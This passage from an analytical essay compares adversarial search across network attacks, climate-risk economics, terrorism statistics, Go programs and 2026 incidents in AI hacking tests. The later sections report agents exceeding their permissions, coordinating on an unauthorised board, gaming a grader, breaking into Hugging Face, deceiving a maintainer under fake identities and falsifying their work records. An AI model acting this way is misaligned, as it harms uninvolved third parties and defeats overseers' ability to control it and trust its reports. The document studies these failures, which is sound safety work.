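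Later work has weakened these conclusions but not overturned them. Magnien and colleagues pointed out that removing a well-connected node also removes its many links. When they measured attacks by the number of links removed instead of nodes, power-law networks were no more fragile than networks whose number of links per node followed a Poisson distribution, which has a thin tail. But removing the same number of links at random didn't break up the power-law networks, so the attacker's choice mattered.

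Magnien and colleagues also tested attackers who knew very little about the network. One avoided nodes with a single link and picked at random among the rest. Removing 29 per cent of the nodes this way broke up a power-law network of 100,000 nodes, which could survive far heavier losses when nodes failed entirely at random. An opponent can therefore do much better than chance without finding the worst attack. Magnien's team concluded that the differences between random failures and attacks were real but "much less striking than generally thought".

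Li and colleagues questioned whether the best-connected nodes are the weak points. They wrote that, at the level of individual routers, the core of the Internet is a mesh of machines that carry a lot of traffic but have few links, because engineers had to balance cost, technology and performance. An attacker who ranked targets by their number of links would miss the core, and his search might do little more harm than choosing targets at random. Defenders could make the same mistake and protect the best-connected machines while a better-informed attacker went for the core.

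### Whether the climate argument survives an opponent

Weitzman's argument for spending heavily against a climate catastrophe depends on three assumptions that could fail against an opponent. The first is that the distribution of losses exists before anyone responds to it. The second is that past observations are evidence about that same distribution. The third is that spending can remove part of the bad tail, but against an opponent it might only move the losses elsewhere.

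Weitzman's theorem assumes that the distribution of losses is fixed in advance, but an opponent chooses his attack in response to the defence. If he can search only *n* attacks, though, he can multiply Weitzman's gauge of uncertainty by at most *n*. Weitzman measures losses in logarithms of consumption, which doesn't change this limit, because the attack that is worst on one scale is also worst on the other. The search therefore can't make a finite gauge infinite, though the gauge may already be infinite because of uncertainty about the scale of losses. Someone who wants to apply the theorem to AI still has to argue that people can't bound how much harm AI systems could do, even after showing that the systems are opponents.

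Even without a fat tail, an opponent's search can change what people should pay to remove a risk. Suppose that each possible attack has one chance in 20,000 of destroying civilisation, and that civilisation is worth 1,000 times a year's consumption per person. By the formula behind Weitzman's example, removing the risk from one random attack is worth about 5 per cent of consumption. If an opponent examines 100 such attacks and uses any fatal one he finds, the risk rises to about 0.5 per cent, and removing it is worth 83 per cent of consumption. The result depends entirely on estimates of the single-attack risk and the search effort, which nobody has measured for AI.

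In Weitzman's model, all observations come from one distribution, so old data stay valid and more data bring people closer to the truth. He admitted that real warming is an evolving process and said that the difficulty of learning about extremes applies to it "much more forcefully".

When attackers become able to search more options, records of past attacks can still give the right tail index but understate the scale of future losses. Suppose that defenders have a long record of attacks by people who each examined ten options, with losses that follow the power law. The typical loss is about 6, and the defenders can estimate the tail index, which measures how quickly extreme losses thin out, from the largest losses. If new tools then allow attackers to examine 1,000 options, the index is still right, but the typical loss rises to 128, about twenty times the typical loss in the record.

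Jones and colleagues can allow for a longer search like this in their forecasts, but not for new kinds of request. They hope that future requests will often resemble past ones, which is reasonable for ordinary customers. Angell and colleagues tested their own forecasts on 7,725 requests, using 30 per cent for estimation and the other 70 per cent to represent later use. Both parts came from the same collection, so the test shows that the method can extrapolate to a larger number of similar requests, but not that it works when an opponent changes his requests.

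An opponent who knows that defenders keep records can also choose what goes into them. If he examines 1,000 attacks and uses only mild ones for several years, the defenders may estimate a thin tail with great confidence, and more data of that sort would make their estimate worse. This does more damage to the argument than anything else an opponent can do, because Weitzman's method relies on observations to narrow the uncertainty, however slowly.

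Weitzman wanted economists to ask what it would cost to slim the tail of losses and how much of the "bad fat" that would remove. If the hazard is inert, blocking half of all possible events, chosen without regard to their size, halves the expected loss. The same defence leaves an opponent who examines 1,000 attacks with about 500 that work, and he uses the most damaging one.

| Share of attacks blocked | Fall in expected loss, random event | Fall, opponent with power-law losses | Fall, opponent with exponential losses |
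|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 37% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 78% | 31% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 62% |

The spending reduces the expected loss in every case, so it doesn't merely move the harm from one attack to another. But it achieves less than it would against a random event, and the difference is largest when the tail is thin. Under the exponential, the worst few attacks are all about equally bad, and an opponent who loses one uses the next. Blocking half of the attacks still halves the chance of the most extreme losses, as it would with a random event, unless search effort is so uncertain that its average is infinite. With *v* at 0.5, for example, blocking 99 per cent of attacks would cut the chance of an extreme loss by only 90 per cent.

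Defenders do much better if they can find the worst attacks themselves. Under the power law, blocking the worst of the opponent's 1,000 attacks reduces the expected loss from 268 to about 89, and blocking the worst ten reduces it to about 21. Blocking the worst attack also makes the tail thinner, because a loss greater than *x* then requires at least two of the 1,000 attacks to be that bad. This doubles the tail index from 1.5 to 3. But if there is a 1 per cent chance that the defenders have overlooked the worst attack, the index goes back to 1.5. Extreme losses are then a hundred times rarer than without the defence, though still about ten times more likely than with a random event.

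Limiting the damage an attack can do is especially valuable against an opponent. Suppose that backups, spare capacity or separate power supplies keep every loss below 50. Random events under the power law rarely cause that much damage, so the limit reduces their expected loss by only about 9 per cent. It reduces the expected loss from an opponent who examines 1,000 attacks by about 82 per cent, from 268 to just under 50, because the most damaging attack he finds would usually have exceeded the limit. Weitzman suggested judging the price of insurance against extreme warming by what homeowners pay for fire insurance and what the United States spends on countering terrorism and on missile shields. Fire is a fair comparison for the climate, but terrorists and hostile governments can look for an attack that the spending doesn't cover. A dollar spent guarding against them may therefore buy much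 less safety unless it also limits what the worst attack can do.

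## How far human attackers have looked for the worst outcome

The calculations about search effort assumed an opponent who examines many attacks, knows what each would do and carries out the worst. Real attackers may search carelessly, or may not be trying to cause the most harm. Terrorists provide the best evidence on both points, because researchers have catalogued tens of thousands of their attacks since 1968 and know when governments introduced many of the defences.

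### What replaced hijacking

On 5 January 1973, American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors, and airports elsewhere soon did the same. Until then, hijackers had seized more than 16 aircraft a quarter worldwide. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) asked whether the detectors had reduced terrorism or only changed its form. They used quarterly counts of transnational attacks (those involving more than one country) from 1968 to 1988, and tested five other policies the same way.

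Their method predicts the number of attacks of each kind in a quarter from the numbers of every kind in recent quarters. This accounts for ordinary waves of violence, such as a run of kidnappings that tends to follow a run of hijackings. To estimate a policy's effect on each kind of attack, the method includes a variable that is 0 before the policy begins and 1 afterwards.

*Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler 2003) reports that metal detectors led to an estimated 14 fewer hijackings a quarter, but almost 12 more hostage-takings that didn't involve aircraft and 7 more assassinations. The increases exceed the fall in hijackings by about five attacks a quarter, although incidents involving diplomats also fell. Stronger defences at American embassies had a similar effect. Attacks on American diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three after October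 1976, but terrorists killed more diplomats and soldiers outside embassy walls. Sandler thought these replacement attacks harmed society more than the attacks the defences had prevented.

The evidence for displacement is thinner than these figures suggest. A study of this kind cannot separate the effects of the detectors from those of anything else that changed in early 1973. Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, searched more than 20,000 studies of terrorism and found only seven with moderately rigorous evaluations. According to a summary of their airport security results on CrimeSolutions, an American government website that rates crime-prevention methods, hijackings fell by about six per period across five studies and other attacks rose by about seven, and the net change was not statistically significant. Four of the five studies used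 data from between 1968 and 1988, so they do not independently confirm one another.

Better security can also deter attacks, not only displace them. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, found that new hijacking attempts became less likely when detectors and police at checkpoints made capture more certain. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, studied groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors arrived. They found that some other kinds of attack increased while others decreased, as if the detectors had also protected targets they didn't cover.

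Even the attackers who switched methods don't seem to have been searching for the worst outcome. Someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible and could no longer hijack a plane would have little reason to turn to kidnapping. Hostage-takers usually want ransom, publicity or the release of prisoners, and they can get these without an aircraft.

In *Distribution of Transnational Terrorism Among Countries by Income Classes and Geography*, Enders and Sandler (2005) found no general shift of terrorism from rich countries to poor ones after the attacks of September 2001, except in attacks that killed or injured Americans. Many people had expected such a shift because rich countries were tightening their security. Attacks did shift towards the Middle East and Asia. Enders and Sandler wrote that American homeland security had secured America "but not necessarily Americans". They also pointed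 out that terrorists may keep attacking a well-guarded target if they value it enough.

### What the hijackers of 2001 studied

The 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry into the attacks, found much stronger evidence of deliberate search. It concluded that all 19 hijackers passed through a checkpoint system that they "had evidently analyzed and knew how to defeat". *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks*, a preliminary account by the Commission's staff, explains that al-Qaeda could have learned about the system's weaknesses from government auditors, who had published many of them over twenty years, and from journalists, who had repeated them. Al-Qaeda's agents also took surveillance flights and revised the plan as they learned more.

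The defences worked as designed, but officials had thought the main danger was a bomb in the luggage of someone who would not board the plane. A computer program picked out 10 of the 19 hijackers as possible risks, but this only led the airlines to check their hold luggage or delay loading it, which had no effect on hijackers who checked no bags.

Even so, the 9/11 planners' search for the worst outcome had limits. The 9/11 Commission found no evidence that lax security at particular airports influenced the choice of targets. The hijackers booked flights with heavy fuel loads on the types of aircraft they had trained to fly. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who proposed the operation, later claimed that he had wanted to use ten planes but Bin Laden reduced the plan because it was too large and complex. Several recruits then dropped out or failed to enter the United States. If his account is true,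 the planners of the deadliest terrorist attack on record chose a smaller version of the worst attack they had thought of because they wanted it to succeed.

### Aiming high and failing

Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult, did aim for the worst outcome. According to Bleek's *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, the cult's biological weapons programme in the 1990s was the most extensive yet discovered outside a government. The programme failed repeatedly. The cult caused its best-known deaths with the chemical nerve agent sarin, which it released on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

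*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) uses senior members' accounts to examine the difficulties the cult met. At the launch of the study's first edition, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, said that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but that growing bacteria takes a feel for the work that people acquire only in a laboratory (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The cult could not buy this skill as quickly as it could buy equipment.

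Aum is weak evidence about how often other groups would fail. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* treats the cult's biological programme as a key case because there are so few cases. Bleek also concluded that repeated failure did not dissuade the cult. A group that keeps trying after each failure will eventually learn something or run out of money, members or time. In Aum's case, the police ended its efforts after the attack in Tokyo.

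Most recorded terrorist attacks do much less harm than the worst ones. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, used a database of more than 28,000 attacks between 1968 and 2006. Only about 38 per cent killed or injured anyone. The deadly attacks killed 4.35 people on average, and only 6 per cent of them killed twelve or more. Some of the attackers in the database never intended to kill, so the figures reflect modest aims as well as poor skills.

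Mueller and Stewart (2011) argued that American security policy ignored this record. Increases in domestic security spending had totalled more than a trillion dollars over the decade after 2001, and they thought officials had justified them by concentrating on worst cases and neglecting their probability. In a summary that Washington Monthly published, they also accused officials of exaggerating terrorists' abilities and of adding probabilities that should be multiplied. For example, if a bridge scored 0 out of 10 for the chance that anyone will attack it, 10 for weakness and 10 for importance, adding would give 20 out of 30, while multiplying would give zero, which is the right answer if nobody will attack.

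*Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, a later article by Mueller and Stewart, puts the increase in domestic counterterrorism spending at $75 billion a year. They called this conservative because it omits nearly $50 billion in other costs, such as time spent in airport queues, and $10 billion in costs to companies. The 2001 attacks killed almost 3,000 people and caused more than $80 billion in losses, by the estimate that Enders and Sandler quote. At $10 million a life, the total is about $110 billion, so by this measure the extra spending would have to prevent two attacks of that size every three years to pay for itself.

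Whether that is plausible depends on the number of plots as well as the plotters' skill. If each plot had a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, 20 plots would give an 18 per cent chance of at least one, and 200 would give an 87 per cent chance. The Irish Republican Army (IRA) made the same point after its bomb narrowly missed Margaret Thatcher in Brighton in 1984. In a letter that Sandler quotes, it told the government that it had to be lucky only once, while its targets had to be lucky always.

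### What a quiet record can show

Before September 2001, nobody had hijacked or bombed an American airliner in the United States for more than ten years. According to the 9/11 Commission's staff, many officials took this as confirmation that checkpoint screening worked, although published studies had repeatedly shown that it didn't. People could make the same mistake with the whole record of terrorism if the severity of attacks has a fat tail.

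Clauset and colleagues fitted a power law to the 547 attacks that killed at least twelve people. They reported an exponent of 2.38, equivalent to a tail index of 1.38, with a standard error of 0.06. This means that each time the minimum death toll doubles, attacks at least that deadly become about 2.6 times rarer. If the power law is the right model, the true index probably lies between about 1.26 and 1.50. They also fitted subsets of the data, counting injuries as well as deaths.

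| Attacks | Number in the tail | Tail index (standard error) | How much rarer an attack twice as large is |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, by deaths | 547 | 1.38 (0.06) | 2.6 times |
| In industrialized countries, by casualties | 158 | 1.02 (0.09) | 2.0 times |
| In other countries, by casualties | 438 | 1.51 (0.07) | 2.8 times |
| With explosives, by casualties | 412 | 1.52 (0.07) | 2.9 times |
| With chemical or biological agents, by casualties | 19 | 0.5 (0.2) | 1.4 times |

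The index for industrialized countries is too close to 1 to tell from the data whether average casualties are finite. The index for chemical and biological attacks is even lower, but it is based on 19 attacks, and the casualty figure for the largest of them is too high.

The fit also shows that a record with no extremely deadly attack is weak evidence that one cannot happen. The attack on the World Trade Center killed 2,749 people in the database, about 229 times the threshold of twelve. Under the power law, about one in 1,800 attacks above the threshold would be at least that deadly. Among the 547 attacks above the threshold, the expected number is about 0.3, and the chance of at least one is about 26 per cent. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, allowed for other shapes of tail and estimated the chance at 11 to 35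 per cent. Most worlds with the same tail would therefore have had no such attack since 1968, and officials there might have concluded that terrorists could not kill thousands of people at once.

Under the power law, an attack ten times as deadly would be 24 times rarer, with about a 1 per cent chance of happening in the 38 years of data. The absence of such an attack is therefore only weak evidence against the power law. Someone who began with even odds between the power law and the view that such an attack is impossible would lower the probability of the power law only from 50 per cent to about 49.7.

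Death counts understate the danger because they leave out how many people near misses could have killed. The truck bomb at the World Trade Center in 1993 killed six people, so it falls below the threshold of the fit. Sandler conjectured that the same bomb, placed slightly differently, could have killed more people than the attacks of 2001.

The fat tail weakens Mueller and Stewart's argument without refuting it. With an index of 1.38, attacks at least as deadly as the one in 2001 would on average kill about 3.6 times as many people as it did. If the other losses grew in proportion, the average cost would be about $400 billion. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2013) notes that Clauset and Woodard's forecasts of the chance of at least one such attack between 2012 and 2021 ran from 4 to 94 per cent, depending on the model and the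 assumed number of attacks. The expected yearly loss would then be between about $1.6 billion and $112 billion. Even at the high end, the $75 billion would have to prevent two thirds of the loss to be worthwhile.

No attack that deadly happened in those years, which is strong evidence against the 94 per cent forecast but very little against the 4 per cent one. Mueller and Stewart can also object that a power law fitted to past attacks may not hold for attacks deadlier than any in the data, which would need skills that few groups have. Aum's failures support this objection. We cannot tell from the record of human attackers what would happen if those skills became easier to get.

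### Whether AI removes the limits

Researchers have proposed two explanations for the power law, and both suggest ways AI could change it. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) describes the earlier one, by Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, as a competition between terrorists and states in which larger planned attacks are exponentially less likely to happen. If the number of people a plot could kill doubles with each month of preparation, and 38 per cent of plots survive each month without being caught or abandoned, an attack twice as large is 2.6 times as rare, which gives the observed index of 1.38.

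If AI tools let plotters make the same progress in two thirds of the time, while police still caught them at the old rate, the index would fall to 0.92, and the tail would be fat enough to make the average infinite. If police also worked 1.5 times as fast, the index would return to 1.38. Speeding up plotters relative to police can therefore make the tail itself fatter, which a search over a fixed number of attacks can't do. This is only a toy model, and nobody has measured either rate.

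The other explanation is that terrorist cells merge and break up until their sizes follow a power law, and that larger cells carry out deadlier attacks. AI might break the link between a cell's size and the harm it can do. Under the RMS estimate, a ten-member plot escapes detection 5 per cent of the time and a three-member plot about 41 per cent of the time. An AI system that let three people do the work of ten would make their plot about eight times as likely to escape detection, even if it gave them no new knowledge.

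Of the limits on attackers, researchers have tested skill most directly. Language models do very well on written tests of biological knowledge, and the best outperform experts on questions about planning and troubleshooting laboratory work. To test whether the models also help novices in the laboratory, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models from mid-2025. Of those with the models, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without. Independent judges assessed the results, and the researchers registered their analysis plan before they learned who was in which group. Most earlier hands-on studies had involved ten people or fewer, or had lasted only a short time.

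The result fits Danzig's account of tacit skill. It is also a reason for caution in inferring an AI system's danger from its test scores, since these models scored high but the novices who used them did no better overall.

But the percentages correspond to about four successes in one group and five in the other. With so few, a standard calculation gives a 95 per cent range for the models' effect, from cutting the completion rate to about a fifth of what it would otherwise be to nearly tripling it. The trial therefore makes a very large benefit from those models unlikely, but it could easily have missed a doubling.

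The trial did not test later models, which might give clearer advice, notice a beginner's mistakes from photographs or guide a person through months of practice. Only another trial could measure their effect. The first trial also did not measure how much a model would help a trained biologist, who already has the hands-on skill and may lack only some specialist knowledge. Completing the sequence is far from making a weapon, so even a large improvement in novices' results would not mean that a novice could carry out an attack.

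The average novice's performance is also the wrong measure if an attacker can recruit, because a group needs only one member who can finish the sequence. With a completion rate of 5.2 per cent, a group of 20 beginners would have about a 66 per cent chance of including at least one such person. With a rate of 6.6 per cent, the chance would be 74 per cent.

A modest improvement in skill could matter more than it seems, because it might change which attack people attempt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group wants to kill as many people as it can. A bombing has an even chance of killing 20, while a biological attack has one chance in 2,000 of killing 10,000. The expected deaths are ten from the bombing and five from the biological attack, so the group chooses the bombing. If AI triples the biological attack's chance of success, its expected deaths rise to 15 and the group switches. The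 average harm rises by only half, but the chance of 10,000 deaths goes from zero to about one in 670. An analyst who tripled the past rate of biological attacks would miss this increase, because that rate was zero.

The switch could also go the other way. Aum had more success with chemicals than with bacteria, and when some methods became harder, the groups that Enders and Sandler studied turned to others that were still practical. If AI helps people write malicious software much more than it helps them work in a laboratory, some attackers may move from physical violence to computer crime. Failed computer attacks often cost little and rarely lead to arrest, so the lack of hands-on skill and the fear of capture that have limited terrorists would restrain these attackers less.

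## How far AI systems have looked for weaknesses in defences

The board game Go provides a controlled test of what weaknesses a program can find when it can try an attack millions of times. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, a free program that plays Go far better than any human. They trained a second program against a fixed copy of KataGo and rewarded it only for winning. In the final version of the paper, the attacking program won more than 97 per cent of its games while KataGo played at superhuman strength.

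The attacking program did not play Go well, and an early version lost to human amateurs. It beat KataGo by steering games towards positions in which KataGo treats a large ring of its own stones as safe until it is too late to save them. The same approach beat other leading programs. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned it and won 14 of 15 games against a superhuman program without a computer's help. KataGo had played millions of games against itself in training and still misjudged these positions, a serious weakness that its results against ordinary opponents did not reveal.

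Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues tested three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first trained the program on hand-made examples of the dangerous positions, the second trained an attacker and a defender against each other over many rounds, and the third replaced the type of neural network inside the program. Some repairs stopped known attacks, but none stopped a new attacker trained against the repaired program, and most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. Two years after the flaw came to light, programs that no human could beat in ordinary play could still lose most of their games to an opponent trained to beat them.

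The experiments favoured the attacker in some ways. It could play as often as it liked, without penalty for losing, against an opponent that never learned from its defeats. But Go has fixed rules and a small board, so a Go program should be easier to defend than software connected to the internet. The researchers also gave the attacker an aim exactly opposed to KataGo's, whereas nobody gave such an aim to the AI agents that broke into real computer systems in 2026.

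### Break-ins during tests

An AI agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, issuing commands and reading the results. Developers test how well their agents can hack so that they know which safeguards to add before release. To see the most a model can do, they usually switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. All the incidents described here happened during such tests.

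The largest case began on 8 July 2026, during an OpenAI test called ExploitGym, which asks agents to attack pieces of software through a specified flaw. Within days, agents had broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the break-in in August. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, carried out a separate investigation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to work alone, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

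OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that its Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations. The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a test of seven models in late July, in which some of the agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

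On 28 September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with software that other people will install. These attacks were all simulated. The Next Web gave the figures in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

| Test | Who investigated | Scale |
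|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs, July | OpenAI; METR and Redwood staff | About 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 in the attack |
| Anthropic's hacking tests, from April | Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular | 6 of 141,006 runs; 3 organisations |
| AISI's test of seven models, July | AISI | 10 of 122 runs; 19 unauthorised actions |
| AISI's simulation with GPT-6 Astra, reported in September | AISI | 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol |

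These rates measure different things, because Anthropic counted every run in which a model could have obtained internet access, while AISI deliberately gave its agents access. In AISI's July test, unauthorised actions occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, in 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and in none of the 44 with the other five models. Zero in 44 runs is still consistent with an average rate of up to about 6.6 per cent across those five models. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and later agents reused them.

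### Open doors and locked ones

Anthropic told its agents that they had no internet access, but after a misunderstanding with Irregular, the test machines were in fact online. The agents used this connection to get into real systems by simple means, such as exploiting weak passwords.

They also searched a good deal once they were through. One agent that could not reach its fictional target scanned about 9,000 others until it found one it could break into. Another needed an account to publish a malicious software package. It tried to get money for a phone number, failed, and then found a free email service that would do instead. The package ran on 15 real computers in about an hour, before the public registry's security removed it.

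AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. None of them tried to break out of the sealed environment that separated them from AISI's own systems. The most persistent agent looked for a weakness in people. It tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

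OpenAI's agents had no direct connection to the internet and could get software only through an internal store. They found flaws in the store's software that its maker did not know about, and used them to get past these restrictions. Of all the incidents, this is the clearest case of AI systems searching a defence for weaknesses.

OpenAI's figures also suggest that agents began searching for weaknesses when they could not solve their tasks by the permitted route. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and its creators had warned that some might be impossible. Those 198 tasks make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board. The earlier calculations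 treated search effort as a property of the opponent or as a result of the cost of searching. In this case it also depended on whether the permitted route worked, so the people who set the tasks partly determined how hard the agents searched.

Sharing discoveries made the search more effective. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 1,200 agents has one chance in 1,000 of finding a particular flaw. Any one agent will almost certainly miss it, but there is a 70 per cent chance that at least one will find it, and once one agent shares it, all of them can use it. On 11 July, one agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, and another confirmed it and posted the method. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about a fifth to more than nine tenths. Some agents also ran experiments that could ruin their own tasks, because the results would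 help the others. Agents working alone would have had no reason to do this.

### What the agents were after

The evidence about the agents' aims comes mainly from the reasoning they wrote out as they worked. Wijk and colleagues judged that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to understand how ExploitGym graded its tasks. The agents had already worked out how to produce the secret codes that counted as answers, but they had concluded from a paper about the test that a second check would read the record of their work and reject any code obtained in the wrong way. They wanted to fool that check, and hoped that Hugging Face held the grader's source code or records of earlier runs.

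Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the grader, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping other agents, with some agents counted in more than one group. About 60 were mainly trying to understand the grader or get at its code, and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or records.

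As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the second check did not exist. OpenAI's grader would have accepted the codes, so the agents could have had full marks without attacking anyone. Instead, they responded to a defence they had imagined by attacking a company that had nothing to do with the test.

The agents' motive resembles a burglar's more than a vandal's. They looked for material about the grader, whereas a vandal, who gains from the victim's loss itself, would have had every reason to use administrator access to Hugging Face's systems to delete data or shut the service down. The attack slowed partly because the agents found nothing useful, although many of the runs also ended at about that time. One agent decided on ethical grounds not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, though it went on using stolen credentials. Another vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private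 dataset, and the agent that had proposed it dropped the idea.

The agents broke into Hugging Face to raise their scores, and the harm to the company was a side effect. Their conflict was with OpenAI, which wanted the scores to measure skill, while the agents chose whatever actions they expected to raise the scores. They took OpenAI's defences into account when choosing those actions, so they meet the definition of an optimizing adversary even though they did not want anyone to suffer.

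An agent can know that an action is wrong without wishing to do harm. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models might not have considered their actions cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues later found that many agents recognised the attack as outside their task. One reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of those did.

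The evidence about motives has weaknesses. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, and most transcripts were extremely long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Copies of the same model made up about 5 per cent of the attackers, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They had also agreed with OpenAI not to examine whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. That question matters because agents that find one target unavailable may turn to another.

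In Anthropic's incidents, the agents usually thought the systems they attacked were part of the exercise, so the harm was mostly a side effect of a mistake. For example, the booby-trapped package also ran on the scanner of a security company that the agent did not know existed. The agent collected the company's credentials and used them to go further into its systems. In AISI's test, by contrast, deceiving a real person was a way to solve the task.

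### What the agents did when something blocked them

OpenAI's agents provide the best evidence of adaptation, because they found another route after OpenAI closed the first. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in the software store. In late June, agents gained administrator control of the store. A security alert on 27 June led staff to the message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. After the store crashed on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, blocked the flaw the agents had used, switched to a fresh copy without the old messages and resumed testing on 7 July. On 8 July, agents set up a new message board by a different method and used a different flaw to reach the internet.

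Enders and Sandler looked for displacement among hijackers in quarterly counts of attacks, whereas OpenAI's agents took only about a day to change their methods in response to new defences. The defences did not change the agents' targeting of Hugging Face, since agents in training had already used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May.

Planning explains only part of this adaptation. The agents that rebuilt the message board ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was in use. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round restrictions. One agent had to give a post on a practice website a particular time. The site did not allow this, so the agent took control of the underlying machine and changed the time there. This kind of probing became more common over one training run. Training had favoured rule-breaking without anyone intending it, much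 as an antibiotic favours resistant bacteria, but the system it produced could also plan.

When someone publicly questioned its code, AISI's most persistent agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. It also got round some of GitHub's restrictions by disguising where its traffic came from, which set off AISI's alarm. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

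Anthropic's three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised in all four of its runs that it was probably inside a real company's systems and carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the malicious package on the real internet would be wrong, but then wrongly concluded that the internet was simulated. A newer, research-only model had already broken in when it concluded that its target was real, and it then stopped. Anthropic warned that three uncontrolled incidents could not establish that newer models behave better.

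Carlsmith worried about a system that behaves well because it recognises a test. Mythos 5 did the reverse and behaved badly in the real world because it wrongly treated the situation as a test. If models learn that tests often look realistic, realism will no longer lead them to treat the consequences as real.

Some of OpenAI's agents also learned to falsify the records of their own work. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, all of them apparently small trials. The agents' reasoning indicated that the entries were meant to deceive the imagined grader, with very little sign of an aim to deceive people. But a falsified record misleads an investigator whatever its purpose, and the researchers could not rule out having missed subtler changes.

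### Faulty tests or misaligned systems

Anthropic concluded that its incidents were closer to a failure of the test set-up than of alignment, and saw no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. The other incidents also give this reading some support. The developers' filters were off, many of OpenAI's tasks were probably impossible, and some of AISI's instructions wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution. OpenAI pointed out that AISI had not told the agents which uses of the internet were allowed.

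Other critics blamed the people in charge. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), an article by the security advisory firm IANS, emphasises the warnings that OpenAI missed. Narayanan and Kapoor also saw the incidents mainly as security failures.

OpenAI accepted that its agents' behaviour was misaligned, but called the break-in "an outlier scenario". It attributed the behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, a model trained to persist for a long time, and messages from other agents. When it repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers use, it found that agents could be more than a hundred times less likely to attack systems outside the task. The results are preliminary and come from OpenAI itself, but they suggest that the July figures are a poor guide to how often the same models would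 attack anyone in ordinary use.

The faulty set-ups gave the agents an opportunity to go beyond the task, but they explain less well why the agents took it. In AISI's test, some agents did so even when they had all the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. Mythos 5 went beyond the task in about a fifth of its runs, while five other models never did under the same general conditions, so the model mattered as well as the test. On 21 July, AISI had reported cheating in every one of its evaluations of hacking ability, so the cheating is hard to call an outlier. The title of AISI's follow-up study of 23 October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, suggests that AISI does not consider the set-up a complete explanation.

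A faulty set-up is also what an optimizing adversary looks for. OpenAI warned in its report that a group of agents may find and exploit a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfect system. The mistake in Anthropic's tests mattered because agents that could not reach their assigned targets looked for others.

Cotra, one of the METR investigators, took a much graver view than the developers. Writing for herself in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she called the attack on Hugging Face a major warning shot and said it might be the last. Her argument depends on what more capable systems will do, which the incidents cannot establish. They do show that hundreds of agents can cooperate to get round a defence without anyone telling them to, which was only theoretical until July.

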